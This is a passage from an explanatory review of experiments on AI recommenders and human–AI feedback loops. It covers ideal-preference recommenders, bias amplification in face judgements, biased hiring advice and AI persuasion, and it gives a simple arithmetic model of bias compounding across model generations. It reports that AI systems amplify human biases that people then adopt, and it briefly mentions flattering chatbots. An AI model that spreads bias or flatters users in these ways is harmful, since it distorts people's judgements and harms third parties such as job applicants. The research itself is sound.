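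In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) built two recommendation systems and tested them on 6,488 people. One system predicted what a person would actually choose, and the other predicted what the person would ideally like to choose.

The system that aimed at ideals received somewhat fewer clicks, but its users felt better off and were more likely to say their time had been well spent. They were also willing to pay more for the service and more likely to want to use it again. However, people reported these benefits after a short trial, and someone may feel virtuous about a recommendation that makes no difference to their life. A trial over several months could show whether people keep following their ideals or grow tired of them.

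The recommender experiments leave the argument for deference largely intact. In both, the system that did worse by users' own account relied on what they clicked and ignored what they would have said if asked. Deference helps a person who asks for fewer angry posts and then sees fewer. The experiments are strong evidence against treating every click as a sign of what someone wants, but much weaker evidence for overruling people who have said what they want.

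### When people take on a system's bias

People and AI systems adjust to each other. This matters for training because the people who rate the next model may already have learned from the last one.

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2025) reports experiments on this effect with 1,401 people. In one, participants glanced at 12 faces and judged whether the group looked more sad or more happy. The right answer was "sad" half the time.

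1. A first group of people answered "sad" 53% of the time, a bias of 3 points.
2. The researchers trained an AI on those answers. It answered "sad" 65% of the time, a bias of 15 points.
3. A new group made the same judgements and then saw the AI's answer. When the AI disagreed with them, they changed their minds about a third of the time.
4. The new group's own first answers also changed, from 50% "sad" before they met the AI to 56% afterwards.

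When people saw other people's answers instead, their bias did not grow significantly. After seeing pictures from an image generator that drew financial managers mostly as white men, participants became more likely to pick a white man when asked which person was a financial manager. Working with an accurate AI, however, improved people's judgements.

The face task had right answers, so these experiments do show people getting worse at it. But the task was artificial and each experiment was short, so the bias might fade once people stop using the system.

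In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people choose job candidates for 16 occupations, with or without recommendations from a simulated AI. The candidates were equally qualified but differed in race, which participants could infer from names and membership of community groups. Without recommendations, or with unbiased ones, people chose candidates of each race at equal rates. When the AI strongly favoured candidates of one race, people chose those candidates up to 90% of the time.

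As Marin-Llobet and colleagues summarise the experiment, people copied a moderate bias almost exactly and resisted only when the bias was extreme and obvious, and then only a little. Participants who first took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status were 13% more likely to choose candidates who went against the stereotype, so people can become more alert. The experiment used invented applicants and measured decisions made in one sitting. If employers behaved the same way, the harm would fall on applicants, who never asked the AI for anything, so a user's right to run their own life would not excuse it.

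People may absorb an AI's views partly because they don't bother to argue with it. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which an AI tried to change people's minds while presenting itself as either a person or an AI. People who thought they were talking to a person defended their position, which reminded them of their reasons for it. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued less and were more persuaded, apparently because they assumed they could not change its mind.

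The AI's advantage shrank when Tomaino's team told people that the AI was open to persuasion. The advantage disappeared when people read a message they could not answer. This may explain why the "AI" label did not change people's judgements in Cheng and colleagues' imagined disputes, where participants read one reply and could not argue back. In a real conversation, the label might make people less critical of a flattering chatbot.

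Marin-Llobet and colleagues argue that the whole process forms a loop. A biased model influences people's decisions, those decisions enter the data for the next model, and the bias grows with each generation. Simple arithmetic shows what this would require. Let *b* be people's bias, *a* the factor by which training multiplies it, and *c* the fraction of the distance that people move towards the AI's bias. After one round, people's bias is

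$$b' = b + c\,(ab - b)$$

In the experiment with faces, training turned a bias of 3 points into one of 15, so *a* was about 5. People then moved about 6 points towards an AI with a bias of 15, so *c* was about 0.4. One round would raise people's bias from 3 points to $3 + 0.4 \times (15 - 3) = 7.8$ points. If the AI had no bias, *a* would be 0 and people's bias would shrink to 1.8 points.

The bias therefore grows only if the AI exaggerates what it learns from people, and the same loop can correct people if the AI is more accurate than they are. The calculation also assumes that people keep the bias until they rate the next model and that nothing else corrects them. Glickman and Sharot did not train a second AI on data from the people the first had influenced. Marin-Llobet and colleagues cite evidence that some biases have grown in newer models, which the loop could explain, but so could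 other causes. A developer could test for the loop by collecting comparisons from two groups of raters, one that has used the current chatbot for several weeks and one that has not. The developer would then train a separate reward model on each group's comparisons.
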